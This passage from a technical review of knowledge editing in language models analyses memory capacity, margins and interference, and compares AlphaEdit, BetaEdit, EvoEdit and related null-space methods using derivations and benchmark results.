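For $d=4{,}096$, the threshold corresponds to about 628,000 facts, or 153 per dimension. The theorem describes the limit of large $d$, and convergence is slow. In experiments by Giorlandino and colleagues, trained matrices stored more facts than the formula predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that would raise the estimate for $d=4{,}096$ to about 860,000.

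A matrix can store even more facts if the right answer only has to rank near the top, which may be enough inside a network whose later layers refine the result. According to a formula by Barnfield and colleagues, a matrix of this size could store about 4.1 million facts and still rank nearly every right answer in the top tenth of the candidates.

### How many facts an MLP can hold

A full MLP layer also computes the keys, and it can spread them over more dimensions than its input has. Nichani and colleagues proved that an MLP of hidden width $m$ can store a number of facts proportional to $md$, again up to powers of a logarithm. Garcia and colleagues found a construction that needs fewer logarithmic factors and gives a bound on the margin.

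Their MLP multiplies two random linear functions of the input entry by entry, $k=(Ax)\odot(Gx)$, and stores the answers under these keys by Kohonen's rule. (They call the input $x$ the key, but here the key is still the vector $k$ that enters $W$.) The dot product of two keys is approximately $(x\cdot x')^2$, with a random error of about $1/\sqrt m$. If the inputs and answer vectors are random and evenly spread, the smallest margin among $F$ facts satisfies

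$$\gamma_{\min}\;\ge\;1-C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}} ,$$

where $C$ is a constant that the theorem does not specify. The overlaps between keys contribute the factor $1/\sqrt m$ and those between answers contribute $1/\sqrt d$. Adding $F$ terms with random signs gives $\sqrt F$, and protecting the worst fact against its best competitor adds $\sqrt{\log F}$. In experiments with randomly generated vectors, this formula closely matched how the smallest margin changed with $F$ and $m$.

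The margin is positive when $md$ exceeds a constant times $F\log F$, so the capacity is nearly proportional to the number of parameters. No design can improve on this by more than a constant factor, because $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each can produce at most $2^{bP}$ different memories. There are $F^F$ ways to assign one of $F$ answers to each of $F$ subjects, so a design that can store every assignment needs $P\ge F\log_2F/b$. The construction uses real numbers, and limiting their precision increases the total number of bits by another logarithmic factor.

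Clustered vectors reduce the margin. For arbitrary inputs and answer vectors, Garcia and colleagues prove a bound of the form

$$\gamma_{\min}\;\ge\;c\,S-P_{\text{key}}\,P_{\text{val}}\,P_{\text{align}}\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}} .$$

$S$ measures the strength of the signal. $P_{\text{key}}$ grows when some key overlaps strongly with many others, and $P_{\text{val}}$ grows when answer vectors are close together. $P_{\text{align}}$ is large when facts with overlapping keys also have answers that are easy to confuse. If the product of these penalties doubles, the MLP needs four times as many parameters to guarantee a positive margin.

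This bound can be too pessimistic for real facts. $P_{\text{align}}$ ignores the sign of the cross-talk, but two subjects with similar keys and the same answer reinforce each other. If the keys for two landmarks in Paris overlap, the overlap raises the score of "Paris" for both, and it only becomes harmful when an edit changes the location of one of them.

### Features in a vector and facts in a matrix

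The number of features one activation vector can represent follows a different law from the number of facts a matrix can store. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider $m$ possible features, of which at most $k$ are active in any input. (In this subsection, $m$ and $k$ are numbers of features, not a width and a key.) The activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength, and a linear probe must recover every strength to within a fixed error.

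They prove that when at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2\log m$ is enough to read the features linearly, and at least on the order of $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ dimensions are necessary. The first result uses nearly orthogonal directions whose cosines are all below $\varepsilon/k$, so $k$ active features together cause an error below $\varepsilon$. A nonlinear method needs only about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions. With linear reading, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions if few are active at once.

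These guarantees cover every possible combination of active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, shows that about $k\log m$ dimensions are enough if linear reading only has to work with high probability for a given combination. For a million features, ten of them active, and an allowed error of 0.5, the construction of Garg and colleagues needs about 22,000 dimensions, while about 1,500 are enough under Vompa's bound for a 99% chance of success.

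A model that can represent exponentially many features cannot necessarily store exponentially many facts. A feature only needs a direction that a probe can read, but the weights have to record each fact, which is an arbitrary pairing of a subject with an answer.

Garg and colleagues also point out that the direction representing one feature must be nearly orthogonal to the probes for other features, but can be almost parallel to the directions that represent those features. A ROME edit works the same way, with $C^{-1}k_e$ as the probe for the edited key.

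### When other answers survive an edit

The margin gives a condition for an answer to survive an edit. Let $a$ be the right answer for key $k_j$, and let $\gamma_b$ be its lead over competitor $b$ before any edits. A series of edits changes the value at $k_j$ by the sum of $p(k_{e_i},k_j)\,\delta_i$, as shown earlier. The answer therefore survives if and only if

$$(u_b-u_a)\cdot\sum_i p(k_{e_i},k_j)\,\delta_i\;<\;\gamma_b\qquad\text{for every competitor } b .$$

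The left side is the part of the total disturbance that favours $b$ over $a$. A disturbance at right angles to $u_b-u_a$ does not affect that comparison.

As an example, suppose that the answers "physics", "medicine" and "chemistry" have vectors of length one at right angles to each other. A preserved subject has scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.6 for them, so the model answers "physics" with a margin of 0.4 over "chemistry". An edit moves another physicist from "physics" to "medicine", with $\delta=(-1,\,1,\,0)$. The preserved subject's scores then depend on its overlap $p$ with the edited one:

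| Overlap p | Physics | Medicine | Chemistry | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Physics |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Physics |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Physics |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Medicine |

"Medicine" overtakes "physics" once $p$ exceeds 0.25, although "chemistry" had the closer score before the edit. The edit lowers "physics" and raises "medicine", so the gap between them closes twice as fast as the gap between "physics" and "chemistry". The smallest margin alone therefore does not determine which answer will rank first. Three edits with the same $\delta$ and an overlap of 0.1 each would have the same effect as one with an overlap of 0.3.

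The answer stays the same, whatever the direction of the disturbance, if the total change in value is shorter than $\gamma_b/\lVert u_b-u_a\rVert$ for every competitor $b$. In the example, this guarantees the same answer up to an overlap of 0.2, somewhat below the true limit of 0.25.

When the overlap is positive, an edit mainly puts at risk the facts that share its old answer and the facts for which its new answer already scores almost as high as the current one. The neighbours in CounterFact share the edited fact's old answer, which puts them at risk for a reason separate from any similarity between keys.

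Under this condition, an edit can have a large total disturbance and still leave nearly all answers unchanged, as long as the disturbance to each of those answers is too small to overcome its margin. In the earlier calculation for 100,000 keys in a Llama-3-8B layer, the squared disturbances added up to six times the square of the edit's own change, but a typical overlap was only 0.0077. In the example above, that overlap would reduce the lead over "medicine" by about 0.015, so the answer would change only if the lead were smaller than that. If the same total were concentrated on six subjects that shared the edited key, all six would change their answers to "medicine".

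### Why a full memory is fragile

As a memory fills up, cross-talk uses up the margin that would otherwise absorb the effects of edits. The estimates above give the following typical figures for a Kohonen memory with $d=4{,}096$, in which the right answer scores about 1:

| Facts stored | Score of the best wrong answer | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 200,000 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
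| 400,000 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 600,000 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

At 400,000 facts, the scores for the right answers also vary by about 0.15 from fact to fact, so about 8% of the answers would already be wrong.

A better matrix avoids these errors but cannot restore large margins. In the large-$d$ limit, the construction in Barnfield and colleagues' proof can give every fact a margin of up to about 0.15 when $n\log n/d^2$ is half its threshold, but only about 0.03 at 90% of the threshold. Giorlandino and colleagues found that trained matrices near capacity give each right answer a score just above the best wrong one.

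Giorlandino and colleagues also describe the set of all matrices that answer every question correctly. This set is a cone, because multiplying a matrix by a positive number does not change its answers. Their replica calculation predicts that the cone narrows as facts accumulate, until any two matrices in it are almost parallel at capacity. To preserve all other answers, an edited matrix must still satisfy every comparison for the unedited facts, and a narrow cone leaves little freedom to do so.

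### Noisy keys need a larger margin

A positive margin at the stored key is not enough inside a transformer, because attention does not deliver exactly the same vector every time. Garcia and colleagues tested this with an artificial task in which a subject appears among meaningless tokens and the model has to produce the answer for that subject. They trained the attention layer to pick out the subject, froze it, and then inserted MLPs of 16 different widths, each trained on 2,048 facts.

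An MLP tested alone answered every question correctly once its smallest margin was positive. The combined model reached full accuracy only at larger widths, where the margin was well above zero. In a separate experiment, attention delivered less accurate vectors when there were more meaningless tokens.

When the answer vectors are randomly spread, moving the MLP's input by at most $\epsilon$ provably lowers the margin by at most a constant times $L\,\epsilon\sqrt{F\log F/d}$, where $L$ measures how quickly the dot products between keys change with the input. The amount of noise the layer is guaranteed to tolerate therefore grows in proportion to the margin and shrinks as the layer stores more facts.

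Garcia and colleagues saw a similar gap in a one-layer transformer trained on sentences about books and their authors. An MLP trained only to rank the right author first was 100% accurate by itself but only about 90% accurate inside the transformer. Training it instead to reproduce the author's whole vector raised its accuracy inside the transformer to 99.8%.

Noise and the interference from an edit both reduce the margin that keeps an answer correct. An edit could therefore leave a fact correct on a short test prompt but make it fail in a longer text, where attention delivers a less accurate vector. Testing preserved facts in several contexts would reveal more of this damage than repeating the prompt used before the edit.

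### Applying the margin to trained models

The condition for survival is exact when the model computes its scores linearly from the layer's value, as the memories in these theorems do. In a trained transformer, the layer adds its value to a running sum, which later layers transform nonlinearly before the model scores any token. There, $u_a\cdot v$ only approximates the score, because it ignores any amplification or correction of the disturbance by later layers.

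The split into signal and cross-talk is also harder to interpret in a trained layer. Garcia and colleagues prove that any MLP is exactly a Kohonen memory with whitened keys, provided that the keys of the chosen examples span the key space. But the proof works for any such examples, whether or not they are facts that the model learned. It also takes the layer's actual outputs as the stored values. With the leverages $h_i$ and whitened dot products $h_{ti}$ defined earlier, the output for example $i$ is

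$$v_i=h_i\,v_i+\sum_{t\neq i}h_{ti}\,v_t ,$$

so the sum over the other examples is exactly $(1-h_i)\,v_i$. It points in the same direction as the right value and contains no error. Measuring harmful cross-talk would require knowing which values training was meant to store.

Some evidence suggests the capacity laws hold for less idealized vectors. Garcia and colleagues recorded the inputs and outputs of the MLP in the middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on Wikipedia text. They built new MLPs to store randomly chosen pairs of these vectors. For 4 to 128 pairs, the smallest margin closely followed the predicted curve. For 512 to 16,384 pairs, the number of parameters needed to recall 98% of the pairs grew roughly as $F\log F$.

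This test includes the uneven geometry of a real model, but its pairs came from ordinary tokens, and it measured the margins of the new MLPs. The number of answers an edit to Qwen would change depends on the margins of the facts Qwen itself has learned.

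## Confining an edit to directions that stored facts do not use

ROME and MEMIT let an edit respond to every direction in the key space, but less strongly to those that ordinary text uses heavily. AlphaEdit blocks those directions completely. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AlphaEdit* that earlier methods must trade off the success of new edits against damage to old facts, and that restricting edits to unused directions avoids this trade-off.

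### From sampled keys to an update

AlphaEdit starts from the same kind of sample as ROME: 100,000 keys from Wikipedia text, which form the columns of a matrix $K_0$. The aim is to find the null space, the set of directions orthogonal to all of these keys. Because $K_0$ has so many columns, the method works with the smaller matrix $C=K_0K_0^{T}$ and decomposes it into eigenvectors $u_i$ and eigenvalues $c_i$:

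$$C=\sum_i c_i\,u_iu_i^{T}.$$

The eigenvectors are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and $c_i$ is the sum of the sampled keys' squared components along $u_i$. The method keeps every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is below 0.01 and discards the others. If the kept eigenvectors are the columns of $\hat U$, then multiplying a key by the projector $P=\hat U\hat U^{T}$ removes the key's components along the discarded directions and leaves the rest unchanged. $P$ depends only on the sample, so an editor computes it once per layer and reuses it for every edit.

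The search for new values works as in MEMIT. Let $K_1$ contain the new keys, $R$ the changes they need, and $K_p$ the keys of earlier edits. AlphaEdit looks for a weight change of the form $\Delta P$ that minimizes

$$\lVert \Delta PK_1-R\rVert^2+\lVert \Delta PK_p\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert \Delta P\rVert^2 .$$

The first term measures how far the new edits fall short, the second how much they disturb earlier edits, and the third the size of the weight change. The solution is

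$$\Delta P=R\,K_1^{T}P\,\big(K_pK_p^{T}P+K_1K_1^{T}P+\lambda I\big)^{-1}.$$

The published formula has $\lambda=1$. Sugawara and Okada (2026), in *FedAlphaEdit*, use $\lambda=10$ and a cut-off of 0.02, which they took from the released AlphaEdit code.

MEMIT protects old facts by including the second-moment matrix of their sampled keys, $C_0$, in the inverse. AlphaEdit removes $C_0$ and inserts the projection $P$ instead. Suresh and Hariharan omit $C_0$ from the ROME and MEMIT updates and describe preservation in those methods as a by-product. But the original formulas of both methods contain $C_0$, so all three methods protect the sampled keys, though AlphaEdit does so differently.

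### Why the sampled values stay fixed

For any eigenvector $u_i$,

$$\lVert K_0^{T}u_i\rVert^2=u_i^{T}Cu_i=c_i .$$

If $c_i=0$, then $u_i$ is orthogonal to every sampled key. If all the kept eigenvectors have an eigenvalue of zero, it follows that $PK_0=0$, and therefore

$$(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0 .$$

The sampled keys return their old values for any $\Delta$, regardless of the size or number of edits. So does every linear combination of sampled keys, so many keys that the editor never sampled may also keep their old values.

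The projection $P$ does not protect earlier edits. An edit through $P$ can succeed only if its key has a component in the allowed directions, and later edits act in those same directions. AlphaEdit therefore needs a separate penalty for disturbing $K_p$, the keys of earlier edits.

### The same idea in continual learning

Continual learning is the problem of training a network on a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*, proposed orthogonal weights modification, which multiplies each gradient step by a projector. In the notation of *Generative Feature Replay with Orthogonal Weight Modification for Continual Learning* (2020), the projector is

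$$P_\alpha=I-A(A^{T}A+\alpha I)^{-1}A^{T}=\alpha\,(AA^{T}+\alpha I)^{-1},$$

where the columns of $A$ are the inputs the layer has already learned from, and $\alpha$ is a small constant. The second form, which follows by algebra, connects this method to knowledge editing. If the old inputs have a total squared component of $c$ along some direction, $P_\alpha$ lets through a fraction $\alpha/(c+\alpha)$ of any update along it. AlphaEdit replaces this smooth decline with a step, letting through everything below the cut-off and nothing above it. If the old inputs span the whole space, $P_\alpha k$ approaches a multiple of ROME's vector $C^{-1}k$ as $\alpha$ shrinks, so ROME's update already amounts to a soft version of the projection.

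Zeng and colleagues tested their method on a classifier that received features from a fixed, pretrained network. After learning 1,000 categories of photographs in sequence, the classifier was 75.2% accurate, compared with 78.3% when trained on all categories at once and 4.3% with ordinary sequential training.

Fang and colleagues took their null-space step from Adam-NSCL, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning*. Adam-NSCL decomposes the second-moment matrix of each layer's inputs from earlier tasks and updates the weights only along the directions those inputs use least. According to *LibContinual* (2025), it accepts every direction whose singular value is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest one. This rule always leaves some directions available, even when no exact null space exists.

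Accuracy on earlier tasks still falls with the resulting updates, although *LibContinual* describes them as strictly avoiding interference. In *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022), it fell by 2.98, 3.66 and 7.19 percentage points on three image benchmarks after a network trained with Adam-NSCL had learned later tasks. It fell by similar amounts (2.83, 3.72 and 6.71 points) with elastic weight consolidation, which only penalizes changes to important weights. Adam-NSCL's final accuracy was about 4 to 7 points higher, so it learned the new tasks better.

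### What the projection costs a single edit

Suppose an editor makes one edit, with key $k$ and needed change $\delta$, with no earlier edits to protect. Let $q=k^{T}Pk$. Since $P$ is a projector, $q$ equals $\lVert Pk\rVert^2$, the squared length of the part of the key that lies in allowed directions.

The best weight change has the form $a\,\delta\,(Pk)^{T}$ for some number $a$, because any other allowed component would make the weight change larger without affecting the output for $k$. The quantity to minimize is then

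$$\lVert\delta\rVert^2\big[(1-aq)^2+\lambda a^2q\big],$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives $a=1/(q+\lambda)$. The update and the share of the needed change that it achieves are

$$\Delta P=\frac{\delta\,(Pk)^{T}}{k^{T}Pk+\lambda},\qquad \text{share}=\frac{k^{T}Pk}{k^{T}Pk+\lambda}.$$

To make the full change, the editor would have to set $\lambda=0$, and the weight change would have size $\lVert\delta\rVert/\lVert Pk\rVert$. Halving the length of $Pk$ doubles it. The formulas give these values:

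| Squared length of Pk | Share achieved, λ = 1 | Share achieved, λ = 10 | Size of an exact weight change, relative to δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 1% | 3.16 |
| 1 | 50% | 9% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 91% | 50% | 0.32 |
| 100 | 99% | 91% | 0.10 |

A key is therefore hard to edit when its component in the allowed directions is small. By the formula, its component in the heavily used, forbidden directions has no effect of its own, although *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* notes that the projection can limit an edit when that component is large. A key whose squared length is 10,000, with 99% of that in forbidden directions, could still be easy to edit because the remaining 1% gives $q=100$.

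The penalty also limits the size of the weight change, which is $\lVert\delta\rVert\sqrt q/(q+\lambda)$ and never exceeds $\lVert\delta\rVert/(2\sqrt\lambda)$. When $Pk$ is very short, the edit mostly fails instead of producing a huge weight change. AlphaEdit also spreads each edit over several layers, five in Llama-3-8B, so a key that is hard to edit in one layer may be easier to edit in another.

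A different key $k_j$ receives the change

$$\frac{k^{T}Pk_j}{k^{T}Pk+\lambda}\,\delta .$$

This is Kohonen's crosstalk again, with the dot product taken only over the allowed directions. The edit carries over to a paraphrase only if the paraphrase's key overlaps with $k$ in those directions. The same kind of overlap can disturb an unrelated fact whose key the sample does not represent.

### Leakage through the cut-off

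The proof of preservation requires eigenvalues of exactly zero. If the sampled keys span the whole key space, as they typically do, there are none, and AlphaEdit's allowed directions are only those that the sample uses least. The change in the sampled values is then

$$\lVert \Delta PK_0\rVert^2=\sum_{i\ \text{allowed}}c_i\,\lVert \Delta u_i\rVert^2\;\le\;\tau\,\lVert \Delta P\rVert^2,$$

where $\tau$ is the cut-off. Together with the limit on the size of the weight change, this means that a single edit can shift the sampled values by at most $\sqrt{\tau/\lambda}\,\lVert\delta\rVert/2$ in total. That is 5% of $\delta$ with the published settings and 2.2% with $\lambda=10$ and $\tau=0.02$.

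The meaning of these percentages depends on the scale of $C$. If $C$ is a sum over the sample, they limit the combined disturbance of all 100,000 keys. If $C$ is an average, they limit the root-mean-square disturbance per key, and the combined disturbance can be 316 times as large. The scale of $C$ cancelled in ROME's formula, but here it determines which directions fall below the cut-off. The same sample might have no eigenvalues below 0.01 when $C$ is a sum and thousands when it is an average.

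If the sample spans the key space, projecting cannot reduce the total disturbance below ROME's, which is the smallest possible for a given change at $k$. For example, suppose $C$ has an eigenvalue of 1 along the first axis and 0.005 along the second, and the edited key is $(1,\,0.1)$. AlphaEdit's projection $P$ removes the first axis, so an exact edit must use the second more heavily than ROME does. It adds $\delta$ times the row $(0,\,10)$, for a total squared disturbance of $0.005\times10^2=0.5$ in units of $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. ROME adds $\delta$ times the row $(0.33,\,6.67)$, for a total of 0.33.

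In the *BetaEdit* measurements described earlier, this leakage was often larger with AlphaEdit than with MEMIT, and it grew whether or not AlphaEdit protected earlier edits. MEMIT's objective contains a term for this disturbance. AlphaEdit omits this term on the assumption that the projection has already removed the disturbance.

Leakage can increase without causing more wrong answers, because it includes shifts too small to overcome a fact's margin and shifts in values that do not belong to any fact.

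### Restoring the penalty

BetaEdit, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, keeps the projector but puts the missing term back into the objective. In place of AlphaEdit's update it uses

$$\Delta P=R\,K_1^{T}P\,\big(\lambda_2I+(K_1K_1^{T}+\lambda_1K_0K_0^{T})P\big)^{-1},$$

with $\lambda_2=10$. For a single edit, the achieved share becomes

$$\frac{q'}{1+q'},\qquad q'=\sum_{i\ \text{allowed}}\frac{(u_i\cdot k)^2}{\lambda_1c_i+\lambda_2} .$$

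Within the allowed directions, the edit now relies more on those the sample uses least. Setting $\lambda_1=0$ gives AlphaEdit, while allowing every direction and setting $\lambda_2=0$ gives MEMIT.

BetaEdit also adds the keys of earlier edits to the matrix from which it computes $P$, and recomputes $P$ every 1,000 edits. Liu and colleagues tested it on CounterFact with edits made one at a time. They counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the most probable of all, a stricter test than the usual comparison with the old answer. All three methods in this table protected earlier edits:

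| Model | Edits | MEMIT, efficacy (%) | AlphaEdit, efficacy (%) | BetaEdit, efficacy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5,000 | 87.1 | 0.0 | 89.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 5,000 | 85.3 | 0.0 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 10,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 74.5 | 95.9 | 96.6 |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 27.2 | 82.6 | 86.0 |

Either removing the leakage penalty or computing $P$ without the earlier edits reduced BetaEdit's efficacy after 5,000 edits to zero on Llama and Qwen. On GPT-J, neither change lowered efficacy by more than a point. Llama collapsed when the penalty weight $\lambda_1$ was 0 or 10, while a value of 10,000 restricted the edits so much that efficacy fell.

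BetaEdit delays the damage but does not prevent it. After 10,000 edits to Llama, specificity under the strict test had fallen from 21.8% to 10.2%.

### Updating and merging projected edits

Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, protect earlier edits by shrinking the projector. After each batch, their method finds the directions that the batch's keys occupy within the allowed space, ignoring very weak ones, and removes them:

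$$P_{\text{new}}=P-QQ^{T},$$

where the columns of $Q$ are directions of length one at right angles to each other. Later edits then cannot respond to the earlier keys, apart from the weak components the method ignored. The penalty on $K_p$ is no longer necessary, which leaves AlphaEdit's single-edit formula with $\lambda=1$.

Lyu and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, one at a time, with AlphaEdit and with EvoEdit, and measured how well the first 100 survived. Accuracy on the original prompts dropped by 53% with AlphaEdit and by 2% with EvoEdit. Accuracy on paraphrases dropped by 34% and 7%, respectively. After 10,000 edits in batches of 100, AlphaEdit had an efficacy of 66.8% and a specificity of 51.8%, while EvoEdit had an efficacy of 98.3% and a specificity of 63.9%.

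This protection uses up allowed directions. If all 10,000 keys were independent within the allowed space, and none were too weak to count, they would occupy 10,000 of the 14,336 dimensions in a Llama-3-8B layer. EvoEdit's high efficacy after that many edits suggests the original cut-off left most of the key space open, or the edited keys shared many directions. EvoEdit also has AlphaEdit's leakage, since its first projector comes from the same cut-off.

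*LOKI* (2026) avoids sampling keys by projecting the edit onto the null space of the weights, the directions that $W$ maps to zero. It justifies this with a theorem that, if the layer's inputs have changed little since training, every direction they leave unused lies in this null space. But protecting old facts requires the converse, that every direction in the null space is unused. In Llama-3-8B, $W$ maps 14,336 dimensions to 4,096, so its null space has at least 10,240 dimensions, whatever the keys are. If the keys span the whole space, some have components in the null space, which $W$ maps to zero but an edit would act on. *LOKI* also limits the size of the weight updates, which reduces this interference but does not rule it out.

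The projection can also fail when several parties make edits separately and then combine them. Sugawara and Okada studied this case, which could arise if hospitals maintained a shared model but could not share their edit requests. Each party's update has the form $D_iP$. An existing merging method multiplies each update on the right by a matrix $M_i$ that gives more weight to the directions that party edited. Applied to the preserved keys, the merged update gives

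$$\sum_i D_iP\,M_iK_0 .$$

Even if $PK_0=0$, $PM_iK_0$ can be nonzero, because $M_i$ can turn a preserved key towards the allowed directions before $P$ acts on it. Sugawara and Okada divided 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL equally among ten parties. After merging, the part of the weight change outside the allowed directions had 14% of the length of the whole change. Efficacy was 79.7% and specificity was 60.2%, compared with 97.1% and 64.4% when one editor made all the edits.

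FedAlphaEdit fixes this by having each party also send $PA_iP$, where $A_i$ is the second-moment matrix of its edited keys. The merged update is

$$\Big[\sum_i D_iP\,(PA_iP+\lambda I)\Big]\Big(\sum_iPA_iP+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}.$$

Every factor to the right of $P$ now commutes with it, so $P$ can move to the end of the product and act on the preserved keys first. If all parties compute their keys from the same model state, the result equals a single AlphaEdit update for all the edits. The GPT-2 XL test violated this condition because it edited several layers, and changes in lower layers alter the keys in higher ones. Efficacy still rose to 94.7% and specificity to 66.4%. A plain average of the parties' updates also satisfies the constraint, but it weakens each party's edits and left efficacy at 31.2%.

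### Results after 2,000 edits

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to each of three models in batches of 100. On CounterFact, the results were:

| Model | Specificity before editing (%) | AlphaEdit, efficacy (%) | AlphaEdit, specificity (%) | MEMIT, efficacy (%) | MEMIT, specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 89.5 | 98.9 | 67.9 | 65.7 | 51.6 |
| GPT-J | 83.1 | 99.8 | 75.5 | 98.6 | 63.6 |
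| GPT-2 XL | 78.5 | 99.5 | 66.4 | 94.7 | 60.5 |

AlphaEdit was better than MEMIT on both scores in every model. It also generalized well to paraphrases, with success rates of 94% to 96%. But specificity on Llama-3-8B still fell by almost 22 points, so the edited layers must have returned new values for some keys in the neighbour prompts. Either those keys had components that the sample did not protect, or the leakage had grown large enough to change answers.

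The comparison does not show how much of the advantage comes from the projection. *FisherEdit* (2026) distinguishes three possible reasons why AlphaEdit preserves stored facts: the projector, the penalty on the weight change and the choice of cut-off. *BetaEdit*'s results suggest that the projector alone is not enough, since MEMIT with protection for earlier edits outlasted AlphaEdit on Llama and Qwen.

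Sugawara and Okada compared AlphaEdit and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL. After 5,000 edits by a single editor, specificity was 64.4% with both methods, although the part of MEMIT's weight change outside AlphaEdit's allowed directions was 27% as long as the whole change. AlphaEdit's edits succeeded more often, with an efficacy of 97.1% compared with 90.8% for MEMIT, but they did not reduce the measured damage.

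### Reproduction and longer sequences

Suresh and Hariharan repeated the 2,000-edit experiment with the released code. Their main scores on CounterFact (efficacy, generalization and specificity) were all within about one point of the published values.

Suresh and Hariharan's scores for the quality of generated text did not match the published ones. The consistency score measures how closely the model's text resembles a reference article about the new answer. For Llama-3-8B after editing, the published score was 32.4, but the reproduction obtained 3.4. The unedited model also scored far lower than published, 3.6 instead of 24.1, which suggests a fault in the evaluation. They suspected the code that generates text in batches. Replacing it brought the unedited model closer to the published score, but the edited models still wrote incoherent text, and the cause remains unknown.

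Fang and colleagues had also tested general abilities on six language tasks and found no decline after 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan reproduced this result and extended the test to 10,000 edits. On Llama-3-8B, several scores declined steadily after roughly 5,000 to 7,000 edits. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1. The scores of GPT-J and GPT-2 XL started lower and declined less.

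Efficacy on CounterFact changed more abruptly:

| Model | 2,000 edits (%) | 5,000 edits (%) | 10,000 edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

The score compares the probabilities of two answers, so a model that has lost all relevant knowledge would score about 50%. All four models were near that level after 5,000 edits, and their specificity was between 46% and 52%. It is hard to see how another 5,000 edits could have restored GPT-J to 97.8%. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether this recovery is real or an artifact of the evaluation.

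Other measurements support the decline in Llama-3-8B but not in the two GPT models. Lyu and colleagues found an efficacy of 66.8% for AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B after 10,000 edits, close to the 69.4% in the reproduction. But Liu and colleagues measured 95.9% on GPT-J after 5,000 edits, under a stricter test, and Sugawara and Okada measured 97.1% on GPT-2 XL. The studies used different batch sizes, which may explain part of the disagreement. A limit near 5,000 edits is therefore plausible for Llama-3-8B, but there is no good evidence that it applies to every model.

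### Newer models

AlphaEdit's results on models that Fang and colleagues had not tested were uneven. Suresh and Hariharan made 2,000 CounterFact edits to each of these:

| Model | Efficacy before and after (%) | Specificity before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.7, 99.8 | 84.0, 80.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.2, 97.5 | 87.1, 66.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.3, 91.7 | 85.1, 60.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12.8, 45.3 | 86.1, 55.2 |
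| Phi-3-3.8B | 46.4, 48.9 | 54.5, 49.7 |

Qwen2.5-3B lost 4 points of specificity, while the two small Llama models lost more than 20. The failure on Phi-3 is weak evidence about the projection, because even the unedited model hardly distinguished true answers from false ones in this setup. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that Phi-3's merged weight matrices may have prevented the code from locating the subject's key.

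A proposed explanation for the failed edits in Gemma-2 is a normalization step that rescales the MLP's output before the model adds it to the token's vector. AlphaEdit chooses its new values assuming that changes to the output are added unaltered, so the rescaling could make the edits fail. But it does not invalidate the proof of preservation, because if $W$ returns the same value for a key as before, the normalized value is also the same. The loss of 31 points in specificity must therefore come from keys whose values did change.

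## What thousands of successive edits do to a model

In sequential editing, each edit adds a vector to the disturbance of a preserved value. Hu and colleagues write that this sum grows linearly and eventually tends to infinity, and conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason why long sequences of edits ruin a model. But the sum grows linearly only if the vectors keep pointing in roughly the same direction. If their directions are independent, they partly cancel, and the sum grows with the square root of the number of edits.

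### Linear and square-root growth

Suppose that each of $n$ edits changes its own value by a vector of length $\lVert\delta\rVert$, and that a fraction of typical size $p$ reaches some preserved key. Let $\rho$ be the average cosine between the disturbances from two different edits. The expected squared length of the total disturbance is then

$$p^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2\,\big[\,n+n(n-1)\rho\,\big].$$

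If $\rho=0$, the total has a typical length of $p\lVert\delta\rVert\sqrt n$. If $\rho=1$, its length is $p\lVert\delta\rVert\,n$. With the typical overlap of 0.0077 estimated earlier for a Llama-3-8B layer, the totals are as follows, in units of one edit's full change:

| Number of edits | Independent (ρ = 0) | Slightly aligned (ρ = 0.01) | Fully aligned (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
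| 2,000 | 0.34 | 1.6 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 0.77 | 7.7 | 77 |

Fully aligned disturbances would add up to one whole edit after about 130 edits, and independent ones after about 17,000. Even at a weak alignment of $\rho=0.01$, the linear part overtakes the square-root part after about 100 edits and stays larger. Hu and colleagues are therefore right about the long run unless the disturbances average out to zero. The size of that average determines whether the damage appears after hundreds of edits or tens of thousands.

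Their own measurements give a reason to expect some cancellation. The overlaps among their 128 facts averaged about zero, and when two edits make similar changes, a positive overlap and a negative one push a preserved value in opposite directions. But an average near zero does not protect every fact. If an editor changes 2,000 facts about physicists, another physicist's key may overlap positively with most of the edited keys.

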